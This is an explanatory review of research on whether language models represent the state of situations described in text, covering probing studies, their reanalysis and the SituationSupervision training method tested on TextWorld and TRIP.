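# Belinda Z. Li's "Language Modeling with Latent Situations" and training language models on descriptions of state

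## What the 2021 probing study found and left open

In *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (2023), Li, Nye and Andreas proposed SituationSupervision, a method for making language models contradict themselves less often. They train or prompt a model to describe the state of the things a text mentions, so that what the model writes next fits that state. All three worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The method followed from their 2021 study of whether a model trained only on text already keeps some record of the situation the text describes.

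A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Drawing from those probabilities produces new text. Many of the models in this line of work have an encoder, which turns the input into vectors (long rows of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word, and a decoder, which generates the continuation from those vectors. Developers first pretrain such a model on a very large body of general text. Others can then adapt it by fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters through further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, or by prompting, which puts instructions or worked examples in front of the input without changing the parameters.

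Suppose a text describes a room with a chest that contains only a key. The next sentence is "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't mention this. The text could then describe you using the key or doing something unrelated, but not taking an apple out of the chest. You, the key and the chest are entities, which are people, objects or places that the text mentions. Their properties and relations at a given point make up the state, which in this example determines which sentences make sense next.

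In 2021, researchers disagreed about whether a language model could represent the state of the situation a text describes. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued the year before that a system exposed only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) addressed the question empirically by looking for that state inside the model.

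### Reading the state off the encoder

The tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a fact off a model's internal representations while the model itself stays fixed. Li and colleagues probed one proposition at a time. To test whether the encoding of a text contains the fact that the chest is empty, they wrote the proposition out as a short sentence and passed it through the same encoder, which gave a vector *p*. They then took the vectors at the places where the text mentions the chest and averaged them into a second vector, *h*. The probe combines the two:

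score = *p*ᵀ*Wh* + *b*

Each of the labels "true", "false" and "unknown" gets one such score, and the probe predicts the label with the highest. "Unknown" covers facts that the text has not established, such as the contents of a room the player has yet to enter. Only *W* and *b* are trained. The probe is deliberately linear because a larger network might learn to work out the state from the words by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the language model.

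They ran the probe on two models, BART and T5, after fine-tuning each on text from two small worlds. Alchemy is a set of human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in seven beakers. Each text opens with a fixed-form list of what every beaker contains, so a reader can work out the contents after each step. TextWorld generates text-adventure games in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The researchers sampled 4,000 playthroughs from 79 game worlds for training and 500 from nine other worlds for evaluation. All the game worlds had the same room layout and differed only in where the objects were. In both settings, the fine-tuning task was ordinary text prediction (the next instruction, or the next action and the game's response), with no state descriptions in the language model's training data. The researchers used labelled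 states only to train the probe.

In Alchemy, the probe takes the vectors of the opening words about a beaker, such as "the third beaker has 3 red", and predicts what that beaker holds at the end. This can work because the BART and T5 encoders process the whole input in both directions, so the vector of an early word can contain information from later sentences.

The authors scored the results in two ways. The entity score is the share of entities (in TextWorld, also pairs of entities) for which every fact about them is predicted correctly. The whole-state score is the share of texts for which every fact is predicted correctly. All figures are percentages.

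| | Alchemy, whole states | Alchemy, single entities | TextWorld, whole states | TextWorld, single entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| Probe on BART | 7.6 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 95.2 |
| Probe on a randomly initialised model | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

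On single entities in Alchemy, the probe on T5 gets 75.5%, not far above the baselines. A rule that ignores every instruction gets 62.7%, and a probe on a randomly initialised network gets 64.9%. Most of T5's score can therefore be reached without a trained language model.

The whole-state figures look more favourable to the models, partly because the test is stricter. Each instruction alters at least one beaker, so a rule that assumes nothing has changed will almost always get at least one beaker wrong. A probe that got each of seven beakers right 75.5% of the time, independently, would get all seven right about 14% of the time, which matches T5's result. The same calculation gives about 5% for the randomly initialised network, but its actual score was 0.4%, presumably because its errors are concentrated in the beakers that changed. So the probe on T5 does recover some changes that the baselines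 miss.

Most of the effect comes from pretraining. Without fine-tuning, probes of T5 still reached entity scores of 74.1% in Alchemy and 94.3% in TextWorld, while models fine-tuned without pretraining reached only 62.8% and 81.2%. In Alchemy, probes read a beaker's state best from the colour word in its opening description, and words about other beakers gave little more than the 32.4% that comes from guessing the most frequent state. The information was less localized in TextWorld, where probing an entity from mentions of a different entity lowered the score by only one to three points.

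### Splicing two situations together

A probe can detect a correlation that the model never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues altered the encodings and examined what the decoder generated. They used a synthetic version of Alchemy, in which a program can check whether an instruction is possible.

1. Take two texts that open with the same list of beakers. The first goes on to drain one beaker completely, say the first, and the second drains a different one, say the second.
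2. Run each text through the encoder.
3. In the encoding of the first text, cut out the vectors for the words that introduce the second beaker. Paste in the vectors for the same words from the encoding of the second text.
4. Let the decoder write the next instruction from the spliced encoding.

No actual text produced this encoding. But if the vectors carry the state, it should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty, and the decoder should stop generating instructions to drain, pour from or mix either one.

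Most instructions written from the spliced encodings were consistent with both beakers being empty, 57.7% for BART and 75.4% for T5, compared with at most 20.4% and 37.9% from the unspliced encodings. The splice worked better in T5, where 84.5% of the instructions were consistent with the spliced-in beaker being empty, against 64.8% for BART. In both models, about 87% were consistent with the emptiness of the beaker that the first text had drained. This result is stronger evidence than any probe score in the paper, because it links the encoding of the beaker to what the model writes next.

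Li and colleagues acknowledged that their best whole-state score was 53.8%, on tasks they thought most people would find very simple, and that the worlds held only a handful of objects. They could not tell whether a wrong reading came from the probe or from the model. Above all, the splicing experiment related states to behaviour only in a general way, and left open whether errors in a model's output come from errors in its representation of the state. When a model writes "you take the key from the chest" a second time, it may not have represented the chest as empty, or it may have done so and written the sentence anyway.

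### Kim and Schuster's reanalysis

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the Alchemy results using outputs that Li had shared, and sorted the beakers by how hard their final contents were to predict. In 62.7% of cases the beaker ended as it began. In another 24.9% it started with liquid and ended empty, which an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" usually reveals whatever the beaker held before. Only the remaining 12.4% require combining the starting contents with what happened later. For example, someone adds three units of red to a beaker holding one of green and mixes them, leaving four of brown. The probe was right 86.8% of the time on the easier 87.6% of cases and 3.1% of the time on the other 12.4%.

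This seriously weakens the evidence from the Alchemy probe, and the error analysis in the 2021 appendix supports the same conclusion. The probe on BART got 13.3% of the untouched beakers and 44.6% of the changed ones wrong. Every wrong answer was either the beaker's starting contents (36.8% of errors) or "empty" (63.2%). Together with the 3.1%, this suggests that the probe does little more than choose between "same as before" and "empty".

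It is less clear that the fault lies in the language model. In the same appendix, a full BART decoder trained to write out the final state from the encodings got 53.5% of whole Alchemy states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. Kim and Schuster did not discuss that figure. The higher score suggests that the encodings hold more than a linear probe can extract, but a full decoder could also do some of the tracking itself, which the linear probe was meant to rule out. The decoder does need something that pretraining supplies, since it got 0% from a randomly initialised encoder. Alchemy also requires arithmetic and some knowledge of how colours mix, and a model could fail at either without losing track of the beakers.

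Similar objections apply to the other two experiments. In TextWorld, many propositions have the same truth value in every game because the layout never changes. Kim and Schuster set those aside and found that giving the most common answer from the training data, without looking at the text, was still right 88.5% of the time. That makes 96.9% much less striking. In the splicing experiment, the operation behind the transplanted vectors was always a complete draining. The experiment therefore shows that the word "drain" changes the encoding of the correct beaker and that the decoder responds to the change, but it does not show that the encoding would hold "two units of red" after a more complicated history. The chest in the earlier example is also a harder case than a drained beaker, since "You pick up the key" does not mention the chest.

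Kim and Schuster concluded that the evidence did not settle the matter. They then built a test in which a text lists the contents of seven boxes and describes up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. No operation empties a box regardless of what is in it, so no single word reveals the answer. GPT-3 and Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned relative of T5, mostly repeated the starting contents. Only the GPT-3.5 models, whose training data included a lot of code, tracked changes to any real degree. The best-studied of them still identified a box's contents correctly more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on it. But T5 could learn the task when fine-tuned on examples that included the correct contents. It became nearly perfect on new boxes described in the same wording, and it got about half of the changed boxes right when the wording was almost entirely new.

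In the summer-school lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) described the 2021 evidence more modestly than the original paper had. Andreas did not mention the reanalysis when presenting the probe, but pointed out that very simple baselines score well and that in Alchemy a randomly initialised model does about as well as no model. An audience member then asked whether the probe might be detecting something that merely co-occurs with the state. In reply, Andreas also raised a more deflationary reading, that the model just collects what the text has said about each object. Andreas thought this was "probably true", with the text's implications included in what is collected, but maintained that the representations are still "structured and localized and causally implicated in model behavior". The splicing experiment supports that claim, at least for emptiness, but gives little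 support to the 2021 abstract's broader claim that prediction rests in part on an "implicit simulation of entity state".

Later work has moved towards a middle position. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), Kim and colleagues ran the boxes test on the Llama 2, Gemma and DeepSeek model families and found that pretraining on code improves entity tracking. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) summarises the findings on that benchmark as showing a real but limited ability that training on code significantly improves. Li has meanwhile turned to how models track state. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li and colleagues found that transformers can learn efficient and interpretable ways of doing so.

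### Two kinds of error

In *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models*, a master's thesis submitted at MIT in February 2023 with Andreas as adviser, Li returned to the question that the 2021 study had left open. Li divided incoherent output into two kinds of error. A model can infer the wrong state from the text so far, or it can infer the right state and then write a sentence that does not fit it. In the example of the key and the chest, a model makes the first error if it encodes the key as still inside, and the second if it encodes the chest as empty but then writes that you take the key out of it.

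The thesis describes a procedure for telling whether a model inferred the wrong state or failed to use the state it inferred. Any such procedure has to compare the generated sentence with both the true state and the inferred state, so it needs a probe to read the latter. It therefore shares the weakness in probing that Kim and Schuster exposed a few months later. If the probe mostly answers "unchanged" or "empty", the inference errors attributed to the model may be the probe's own. Looking at the output alone does not settle the question either. *Baked-in State Probing* (2022) evaluated models by their predictions, got less favourable results than the probing studies, and could conclude only that the models either fail to capture the state or fail to use it.

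The two errors call for different remedies. More practice at inferring states should do little good if a model already infers the state correctly but ignores it, whereas a model that infers the state wrongly can be trained directly on correct states. Li argued that some models make inference errors that targeted supervision can correct, and had in mind SituationSupervision, a method that Li and colleagues had posted as a preprint in December 2022. Kim and Schuster's fine-tuned T5 is independent evidence that training a model to infer states can work, although their task was to report the state, not to write a coherent next sentence.

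## How SituationSupervision works

Li and colleagues use *T* for the text so far, *S* for a state description, and *T′* for the text that comes next. In one of their examples, Ann spills coffee on her keyboard (*T*), the keyboard is broken (*S*), and she throws it away (*T′*). An ordinary language model learns p(*T′* | *T*), the probability of the next text given the text so far. SituationSupervision also trains the model to produce *S*, on the theory that a model that infers the keyboard is broken will write a more sensible next sentence.

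*S* is only a list of facts about the entities in the text, written as plain English sentences. It does not try to describe a whole world. Andreas gave the reasoning in the 2024 lecture: the world of a story is in some state, that state changes according to the rules of physics and social life, and the text reports part of what happens. To predict the next sentence reliably, one has to work back from the text to the state and then forward to what could happen next. As a formula, with the sum running over all possible state descriptions:

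p(*T′* | *T*) = Σ p(*S* | *T*) · p(*T′* | *S*, *T*)

Here p(*S* | *T*) is high for states that fit the text so far, and p(*T′* | *S*, *T*) is high for states that make the next text likely. Nobody can compute the whole sum because there are infinitely many state descriptions, but the method uses both factors.

### Keeping the language model ordinary

Earlier researchers had designed specialized networks to track state. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) introduced a network that maintains an estimate of the world's state as it reads. It was the first to solve all of the bAbI tasks, a set of simple story-comprehension tests, but it needed 10,000 training examples and did considerably worse with 1,000. Other researchers gave the language model a simulator. For example, Mind's Eye, as described in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026),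 answers physics questions by running a physics simulation and giving the outcome to the language model. This approach requires a simulator that covers the question, and there isn't one for most stories.

Li and colleagues objected that such systems need complex training data, work only in narrow domains fixed in advance, and generally can't benefit from pretraining on huge amounts of plain text. They wanted the advantages of explicit state tracking in a model that is still an ordinary pretrained language model when someone uses it. Their experiments use the TextWorld simulator only to label training examples and to check the model's output.

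### Fine-tuning with a state decoder

For fine-tuning, they used BART-base, a small model with 139 million parameters. Alongside the usual decoder that writes *T′* (the text decoder), they added a state decoder, which reads the same encoder vectors and learns to write *S*. Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to make this total as large as possible:

Σ log p(*T′* | *T*) over all examples + Σ log p(*S* | *T*) over annotated examples

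The sum over all examples is the ordinary fine-tuning objective, and the sum over annotated examples is the auxiliary loss with its sign reversed, because training maximizes the sum here.

The state decoder receives only the encoder's vectors, not *T* itself. If it outputs that the chest holds a key after the player has taken the key out, training adjusts the encoder as well as the decoder. The encoder can reduce the error only by making it easier to tell from its vectors that the chest is empty. The text decoder uses the same vectors, so it also has that information when it generates the next action.

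The text decoder may not use the information, since the objective doesn't directly reward it for agreeing with the state decoder. The method therefore mainly targets models that infer the wrong state. As in the 2021 study, a full decoder may also do some of the tracking itself, so the encoder has less need to learn that part.

Li and colleagues discard the state decoder after training because it is no longer needed, so running the fine-tuned model takes no more computation than running plain BART. Training does take longer. On 1,000 TextWorld examples, it took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, compared with about one hour without state descriptions.

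The idea of a decoder that exists only during training came from work on syntax. *Syntactic Scaffolds for Semantic Structures* (Swayamdipta, Thomson and colleagues, 2018) trained models to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. During training, the models also predicted facts about grammar, such as whether a given stretch of words forms a phrase, but this task was dropped afterwards. The training objective has the same two-part form as SituationSupervision's, but with an adjustable weight on the auxiliary part. SituationSupervision has no such weight, so, at least as the formula is written, the balance between the two parts depends on the number and length of the annotations. A long description of an entire game world could influence the encoder more than the next sentence does.

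Li and colleagues called their objective a straightforward use of multitask training, but said that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied such training to predicting state. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes a similar multitask format, though, and *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* (2022) trains T5 to track what holds at intermediate points in a story. Li and colleagues wrote that *Breakpoint Transformers* differs from their work because it deals with state-tracking tasks instead of text generation and assumes that every example has a state annotation.

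### Writing the state in the prompt

Fine-tuning a very large model takes a lot of compute, and the model may overfit if there are few examples. For GPT-3, Li and colleagues instead put the state descriptions in the prompt, which begins with an instruction and some worked examples and ends with the new text.

In the version for short stories, GPT-3 is instructed to label a sentence "Not OK" if it contradicts what came before and "OK" otherwise. In a worked example, Sam unzips a suitcase, which is labeled "OK". The state description "The suitcase is open" comes next, introduced by the words "Known facts" so that the model can tell it apart from the story. Sam then puts some clothes in the suitcase, which is also "OK". The new text starts with Ann breaking her keyboard. Following the pattern, GPT-3 first writes that the keyboard is broken, then judges the sentence "She typed her paper with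 the keyboard", which should get "Not OK". A new description comes before every sentence after the first to keep the state up to date.

Only the prompted model writes out its state at run time. The fine-tuned model goes straight from *T* to *T′*, and any state it infers stays in its vectors. If the prompted model contradicts itself, a person can read the description and see, without a probe, whether the state was wrong or the model wrote something that doesn't fit it. This assumes that the written description guides the model. Writing the description also requires the model to generate more text and makes the examples in the prompt longer, and a wrong description can cause errors in everything after it.

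This use of prompts adapts the scratchpad that Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had introduced for calculation. (The first author is the Maxwell Nye who co-developed SituationSupervision.) To predict the result of a Python program, their models wrote out each line as it ran, followed by the current values of the variables. They gave several reasons why this should help:

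- Writing more steps gives the model more computation to spend on a hard problem.
- The model can look back at a written value instead of keeping it in its internal activations.
- Writing a value down commits the model to something definite, which should limit the build-up of small errors.

On simple synthetic programs, scratchpads raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. But a scratchpad model trained on only 374 human-written programming problems got 5% right, while a model that answered directly got 10%. So writing out the state does not always help when training data is scarce, which is the case SituationSupervision is meant for.

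In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got similar behaviour from prompts with a few examples of step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues extended the approach from questions with a right answer to text that could continue in many ways. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scratchpads neither check whether one state can follow from another nor keep track of alternative states. Both limitations apply to the prompted version of SituationSupervision at run time, since it writes one description and continues from it.

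### Filling in missing state descriptions

State annotations are expensive to collect, and most texts have none. Latent state inference fills in the missing annotations, using the next text in each training example to narrow down what the state could have been.

The procedure is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a model when some of the data is missing. It alternates between guessing the missing values and refitting the model to the completed data. Li and colleagues use "hard" EM, which keeps a single best guess for each missing value instead of weighing all the possibilities. For fine-tuning it works as follows:

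1. Train the encoder and both decoders on the objective above. Using the annotated examples, also train a separate encoder-decoder to predict the next text with the help of the state description.
2. For each example without an annotation, sample several candidate descriptions from p(*S* | *T*).
3. Rank the candidates by p(*S* | *T*) × p(*T′* | *S*) and keep the best one.
4. Treat the chosen descriptions as annotations, train all the parts for five passes over the data, and return to step 2.

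A story from the paper's appendix illustrates the ranking. In *T*, Tom puts his gloves in a suitcase and checks it in at the airport. *T′* is "Tom boarded the plane without his gloves." Li and colleagues used this story to explain how they wrote state descriptions by hand. The candidates below are partly made up, and all the probabilities are invented. Real probabilities for whole sentences would be far smaller, but only their relative sizes matter.

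| Candidate state description | p(*S* \| *T*) | p(*T′* \| *S*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gloves are in the suitcase. The suitcase is checked in. | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| The gloves are in the suitcase. The suitcase is checked in. Tom does not have his suitcase. Tom does not have his gloves. | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.0048 |
| Tom left his gloves at home. | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |

The short description is the most likely given the context *T* alone, but the longer one ranks higher because it is only 2.5 times less likely given *T* and makes *T′* six times more likely. Anyone who knows how airports work can conclude from the short description that Tom has no gloves with him, but the higher-ranked description states this outright. Li and colleagues also chose to state it when working by hand, because they thought this would strengthen the link to the next sentence.

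Without p(*T′* | *S*), the procedure would tend to choose descriptions that are true but of little use. The factor p(*S* | *T*) is needed because the procedure could otherwise choose the claim that Tom left his gloves at home, which explains the next sentence best but contradicts the story. This factor also discourages unnecessary sentences, because each added sentence makes a description less probable.

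Strictly, the probability of a state given both texts is proportional to p(*S* | *T*) × p(*T′* | *S*, *T*). The training objective has this form, but the ranking step for fine-tuning drops *T* from the second factor. Li and colleagues do not comment on the difference. Omitting *T* probably favours explicit descriptions, since a scorer given *T* could infer from it where the gloves are, and the short description would then do nearly as well.

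When used for prompting, SituationSupervision doesn't change the model's parameters. GPT-3 goes through the unannotated examples one at a time, writes candidate descriptions for each, and ranks them, taking *T* into account. The top-ranked description is added to the prompt with its example, so the model has one more annotated example to follow when it describes the next. As Li and colleagues describe it, the procedure makes a single pass, so an early mistake stays in the prompt and later descriptions may copy it.

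Sharma, Torralba and Andreas had used a similar alternating procedure in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (2021). They trained an agent to do chores in a simulated household, with written instructions for only 10% of the demonstrations, and had the model label the rest. The method in *STaR* (2022), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, is even closer to SituationSupervision. They had a model write out its reasoning before answering each question, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process. When the model answered wrongly, they showed it the correct answer and had it reason backwards.

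A story has no correct answer to check against, so Li and colleagues rank candidate descriptions by how probable they make the story's actual next sentence, instead of filtering them as right or wrong. The model doesn't see that sentence when it generates the candidates, which keeps the sentence from leaking into the descriptions. However, if no candidate mentions the missing gloves, the ranking cannot add them. The procedure also depends on how well the model can already identify plausible states, the same ability it is meant to improve, so the initial annotations have to be good enough to get it started.

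### Which facts to include

A game world contains far more facts than the next sentence depends on. In an example from the paper, the player starts in an attic with an open chest that holds only an old key. The player takes the key and goes east into a kitchen, where a locked red door leads south. Beyond it is a living room with a sofa, which the player has not seen. Li and colleagues compare three kinds of state description:

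- The full state contains every fact about the game world at that point, including the sofa in the living room.
- The known state contains only what the text so far has established. It includes the empty chest in the attic and the locked door in the kitchen, but leaves out the sofa.
- The relevant known state keeps only the known facts that bear on what can happen next. The key and the locked door stay in. The chest drops out, because nothing the player can do in the kitchen involves it.

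A fact is relevant if changing it would change the probabilities of possible next sentences. For instance, if the red door were unlocked, the player would not need the key.

In TextWorld, the simulator provides the full state after every action, and simple rules select facts from it. For the known state, the rules keep all facts about things the player has encountered. For the relevant known state, they keep the player's location, the items in the current room or in the player's possession, and the accessible doorways or neighbouring rooms. Templates then turn each fact into a sentence such as "the door is locked". These rules only approximate the definitions. For example, once the player has encountered the old key and the red door, the known-state rule would seem to keep the fact that the key fits the door, even though the text never mentions it.

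Training on the full state requires the encoder to supply facts that *T* does not contain, which it can only guess or memorize. Known but irrelevant facts can be learned, but learning them takes training effort and doesn't help predict *T′*. Of the three, the relevant known state did best in the TextWorld tests. Leaving out the chest does less harm than it might seem, because the rules are reapplied after every action. When the player returns to the attic, the description includes the chest again, and the model has to infer from the earlier text that the chest is empty.

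The short stories come from TRIP, a dataset of plausible and implausible five-sentence stories, with no simulator to provide their states. Nobody can list every plausible next sentence for such a story, so Li and colleagues settled for including the facts needed for at least one acceptable continuation, the next sentence of the plausible version. The statement that Tom does not have his gloves is included because of what happens next, so whoever writes the description has to look ahead to the next sentence, as in latent state inference. TRIP's own annotations record changes in up to 15 attributes of each entity, such as a shirt going from clean to dirty. Li and colleagues replaced these with their own descriptions, writing them by hand for 16 stories and using GPT-3 to generate them for the rest of the training stories. Most of the state annotations that BART learned from on TRIP therefore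 came from a much larger language model.

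## What the tests on TextWorld and TRIP showed

### The tasks and their measures

Li and colleagues tested SituationSupervision on TextWorld and TRIP, but only TextWorld requires the model to continue a text. In TextWorld games, the player searches a house for a target object. The researchers generated 992 game transcripts for training and 376 for evaluation. Given a game so far, the model proposes up to five next actions, and coherence is the share that the simulator accepts as possible. An accepted action need not bring the player closer to the object. The simulator also rejects some sensible actions, because an action can fit everything the player has seen but conflict with a fact the player hasn't discovered yet.

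TRIP tests whether a model can recognise a contradiction in a story that people wrote. Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021) built it for *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* by hiring crowd workers to write short stories about concrete household actions. Other workers then made each story physically impossible by replacing one sentence with another that had to be plausible on its own. In one story, Ann unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil, opens a book and writes in it. In the impossible version, she hears the telephone ring instead of writing in the book. To notice the contradiction, the reader has to remember that the telephone is unplugged.

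Li and colleagues had their models read one story at a time and label each sentence "OK" or "Not OK". Accuracy is the share of stories judged correctly, but the paper describes the scoring in two ways. One passage counts a story as implausible if the model labels any of its sentences "Not OK", while another requires the model to label every sentence correctly.

It matters which rule they used, because most of the stories are implausible. There are 474 evaluation stories, the same number as in TRIP's validation set, where 322 are implausible. A model that labelled every sentence "OK" would score 32.1% under either rule, only slightly below BART's text-only score of 36.5%. A model that found fault with every story would score 67.9% under the looser rule, higher than all but one of the main TRIP results. Under the stricter rule, it would also have to find the right sentence each time, so GPT-3's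 scores would be much more impressive.

### Scores with and without state descriptions

The researchers trained BART on 1,000 examples, with state annotations on none, 500 or all of them. An example is a single step, such as one action in a game or one sentence of a story. GPT-3's prompt contained either 25 examples from three TextWorld games or 80 examples from 16 TRIP stories. In the partly annotated version, 12 of the TextWorld examples and 20 of the TRIP examples had state annotations. The table gives coherence for TextWorld and accuracy for TRIP, in percent.

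| | Text only | Some examples annotated | Some annotated, the rest filled in by latent inference | All annotated | Text only, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, TextWorld | 79.4 ± 2.4 | 80.5 ± 1.8 | 83.4 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 1.5 | 83.6 ± 2.5 |
| BART, TRIP | 36.5 ± 3.5 | 43.6 ± 1.0 | 43.6 ± 1.0 | 43.0 ± 1.7 | – |
| GPT-3, TextWorld | 67.4 | 68.5 | 75.6 | 73.9 | – |
| GPT-3, TRIP | 59.5 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 70.7 | – |

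Each BART score is an average over eight runs with different training examples. The figure after it is the standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. Li and colleagues ran each prompting experiment once, so GPT-3's scores have no standard errors.

Annotating only some of the examples did little by itself, except for BART on TRIP. It raised the two TextWorld scores by 1.1 points each and lowered GPT-3's score on TRIP by 1.3 points, although according to the paper's caption, prompting with any state supervision helps. In three of the four rows, the improvement came mainly from latent inference. For BART on TRIP, latent inference didn't improve on the model it started from, and neither did annotating the other 500 examples. The researchers suggest that BART had already learned everything it could from the first 500.

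The BART gains are uncertain. On TextWorld, the version with latent inference scored 4.0 points higher on coherence than the text-only baseline. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(2.4² + 1.4²), or about 2.8 points, so the gain is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. On TRIP, the gain was 7.1 points with a standard error of about 3.6, so it falls just short of the two standard errors that researchers commonly look for. A comparison of runs that shared the same training examples might be more precise, but the paper doesn't include one.

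GPT-3's improvement on TRIP is more convincing, despite the single runs, because the side experiments nearly repeat it. Without state descriptions, GPT-3 scored 59.3% with 12 stories in the prompt, 59.5% with 16, and 60.5% with 229 sentences, or about 45 stories. With every example annotated, it scored 68.1% with 12 stories and 70.7% with 16. At least some of these prompts share stories, so they are not fully independent, but a lucky choice of examples is unlikely to explain gaps of 8.8 and 11.2 points. The TextWorld result has no similar support. The partly annotated prompt there took all its annotations from a single game, and another game might have given a different result.

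It is harder to tell whether GPT-3 improved because its state descriptions were correct. In the original TRIP task, a model sees both versions of a story and picks the plausible one, so guessing is right about 50% of the time and the scores can't be compared with those above. Storks and colleagues also checked whether a model could identify the conflicting sentences and the physical states behind the conflict. Their models picked the right story up to 78% of the time, but correctly identified both the sentences and the states for at most 11% of the pairs. When they removed the training on physical states, accuracy at picking the story still reached 75.2%.

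Zhang, Storks and colleagues (2023), in *From Heuristic to Analytic*, found the same gap in text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Li, Nye and Andreas had used. Step-by-step explanations raised its accuracy on paired stories from 70.9% to 75.0%, but it got the story, the conflict and the states all right only 10.8% of the time. Its explanations of the states mostly repeated sentences from the story. Zhang and colleagues then reversed the order, so GPT-3 picked the story first, then the conflicting sentences, and described the states last. Fully correct answers rose to 23.9%, while accuracy fell to 72.6%. Their best fine-tuned model reached 94.3% accuracy and 41.1% fully correct answers.

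In SituationSupervision, GPT-3 writes a description of the state before it judges the sentence. Li and colleagues did not report how often these descriptions were true, so some of the benefit may come from something other than correct states, such as the extra computation that writing a description allows.

All these scores are now out of date. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had language models play ten TextWorld cooking games with a minimal prompt and no supplied state descriptions. The best model without built-in reasoning averaged 95.5 points out of 100, and a reasoning model got 100 in a single run. These scores measure progress in the game rather than the share of actions that were acceptable. But the hardest game takes 44 moves and the models had only 100, so a model that kept trying impossible actions would have struggled to finish.

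### 500 annotations against 9,000 extra texts

Li and colleagues claim that, for fine-tuned models, 500 state annotations help about as much as 9,000 more text-only sentences. Their evidence is one pair of TextWorld scores. BART reached 83.4% with 1,000 examples, 500 annotations and latent inference, and 83.6% with 10,000 examples and no annotations. The result depends on latent inference; without it, 500 annotations gave 80.5%, and even 1,000 annotations gave only 81.5%. They made no such comparison on TRIP.

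The two scores are close, but the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so the annotated version could be five points better or worse than the version with more text. The 9,000 extra texts also may not have helped much, since they raised coherence by 4.2 points with a standard error of about 3.5. If more text does little for BART in this game, matching its effect is a modest achievement.

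Even if the claim is right, annotation is worthwhile only if writing one state description costs less than obtaining 18 more examples of text (9,000 divided by 500). The TextWorld experiments can't test this, because the simulator produces both for free. Elsewhere, text is usually plentiful, but somebody has to write the annotations. On TRIP, GPT-3 wrote them for all but 16 of the training stories, so BART's gain there may partly reflect what GPT-3 had already learned about physical objects.

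Li put the claim more cautiously in the master's thesis, writing that 500 annotations provide the benefits of 1,000 to 9,000 training examples "in some cases".

Space in a prompt is limited, and state descriptions lengthen every example, so a prompt without them can fit more examples. To account for this, Li and colleagues removed the descriptions from a fully annotated prompt and added more text until the two prompts were almost the same length.

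| | Examples, text only | Score | Examples, all annotated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, about 3,200 tokens | 54 | 56.7% | 25 | 65.0% |
| TRIP, about 3,050 tokens | 229 | 60.5% | 80 | 70.7% |

On both tasks, the shorter list of annotated examples did better than the longer text-only list. On TRIP, using nearly three times as many text-only examples raised accuracy by only one point over the original 59.5%. This is better evidence for state descriptions than the BART comparison, at least on TRIP, but it doesn't count the descriptions that GPT-3 has to write for each new text.

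The TextWorld scores in this comparison are lower than in the main table because the researchers scored only GPT-3's most likely action instead of sampling five. With 25 annotated examples, GPT-3 got 73.9% on sampled actions and 65.0% on the most likely one. The scoring method changed the result about as much as the state descriptions did, so the 8.3-point gain is specific to this way of generating actions.

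### Which descriptions helped

The choice of facts mattered in both tasks. When the researchers trained BART to predict the full state of the game world, coherence was 78.0%, slightly below the 79.4% from text alone. Training on the known state gave 79.7%, and training on the relevant known state gave 81.5%. This is the order one would expect if guessing at undiscovered rooms wastes training effort. The differences are small, though. The best and worst kinds of description are 3.5 points apart, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.7, and the paper's description of the gap as substantial is too strong. (It attributes these averages to four runs, but gives the same figures for text alone and for the relevant known state in the main results, where it refers to eight.)

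On TRIP, GPT-3 scored 59.3% with text alone in the prompt, 62.8% with the dataset's original annotations added, and 68.1% with descriptions that Li and colleagues designed instead. All three prompts used 12 stories, the most that would fit with the original annotations, which were much longer. The two sets of descriptions differ in relevance, length and wording, so the 5.3-point difference between them can't be attributed to relevance alone. But it suggests that the content of a description matters, not just whether GPT-3 writes one.

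Zhang and colleagues later made a similar choice when fine-tuning a model on TRIP. They kept only the annotations of states that cause a conflict, and also let the model read both stories together. Fully correct answers rose from 28.0% to 33.8% and accuracy stayed at about 94%, but the model became worse at picking out the conflicting sentences. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

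Li and colleagues also tested whether using the next sentence helps latent inference choose descriptions. They compared latent inference with a simpler procedure in which GPT-3 writes the single most likely description without using the next sentence.

| Partly annotated GPT-3 prompt | TextWorld | TRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Missing descriptions left out | 68.5% | 58.2% |
| Filled in with the most likely description | 72.4% | 65.8% |
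| Filled in with the best-ranked candidate | 75.6% | 67.1% |

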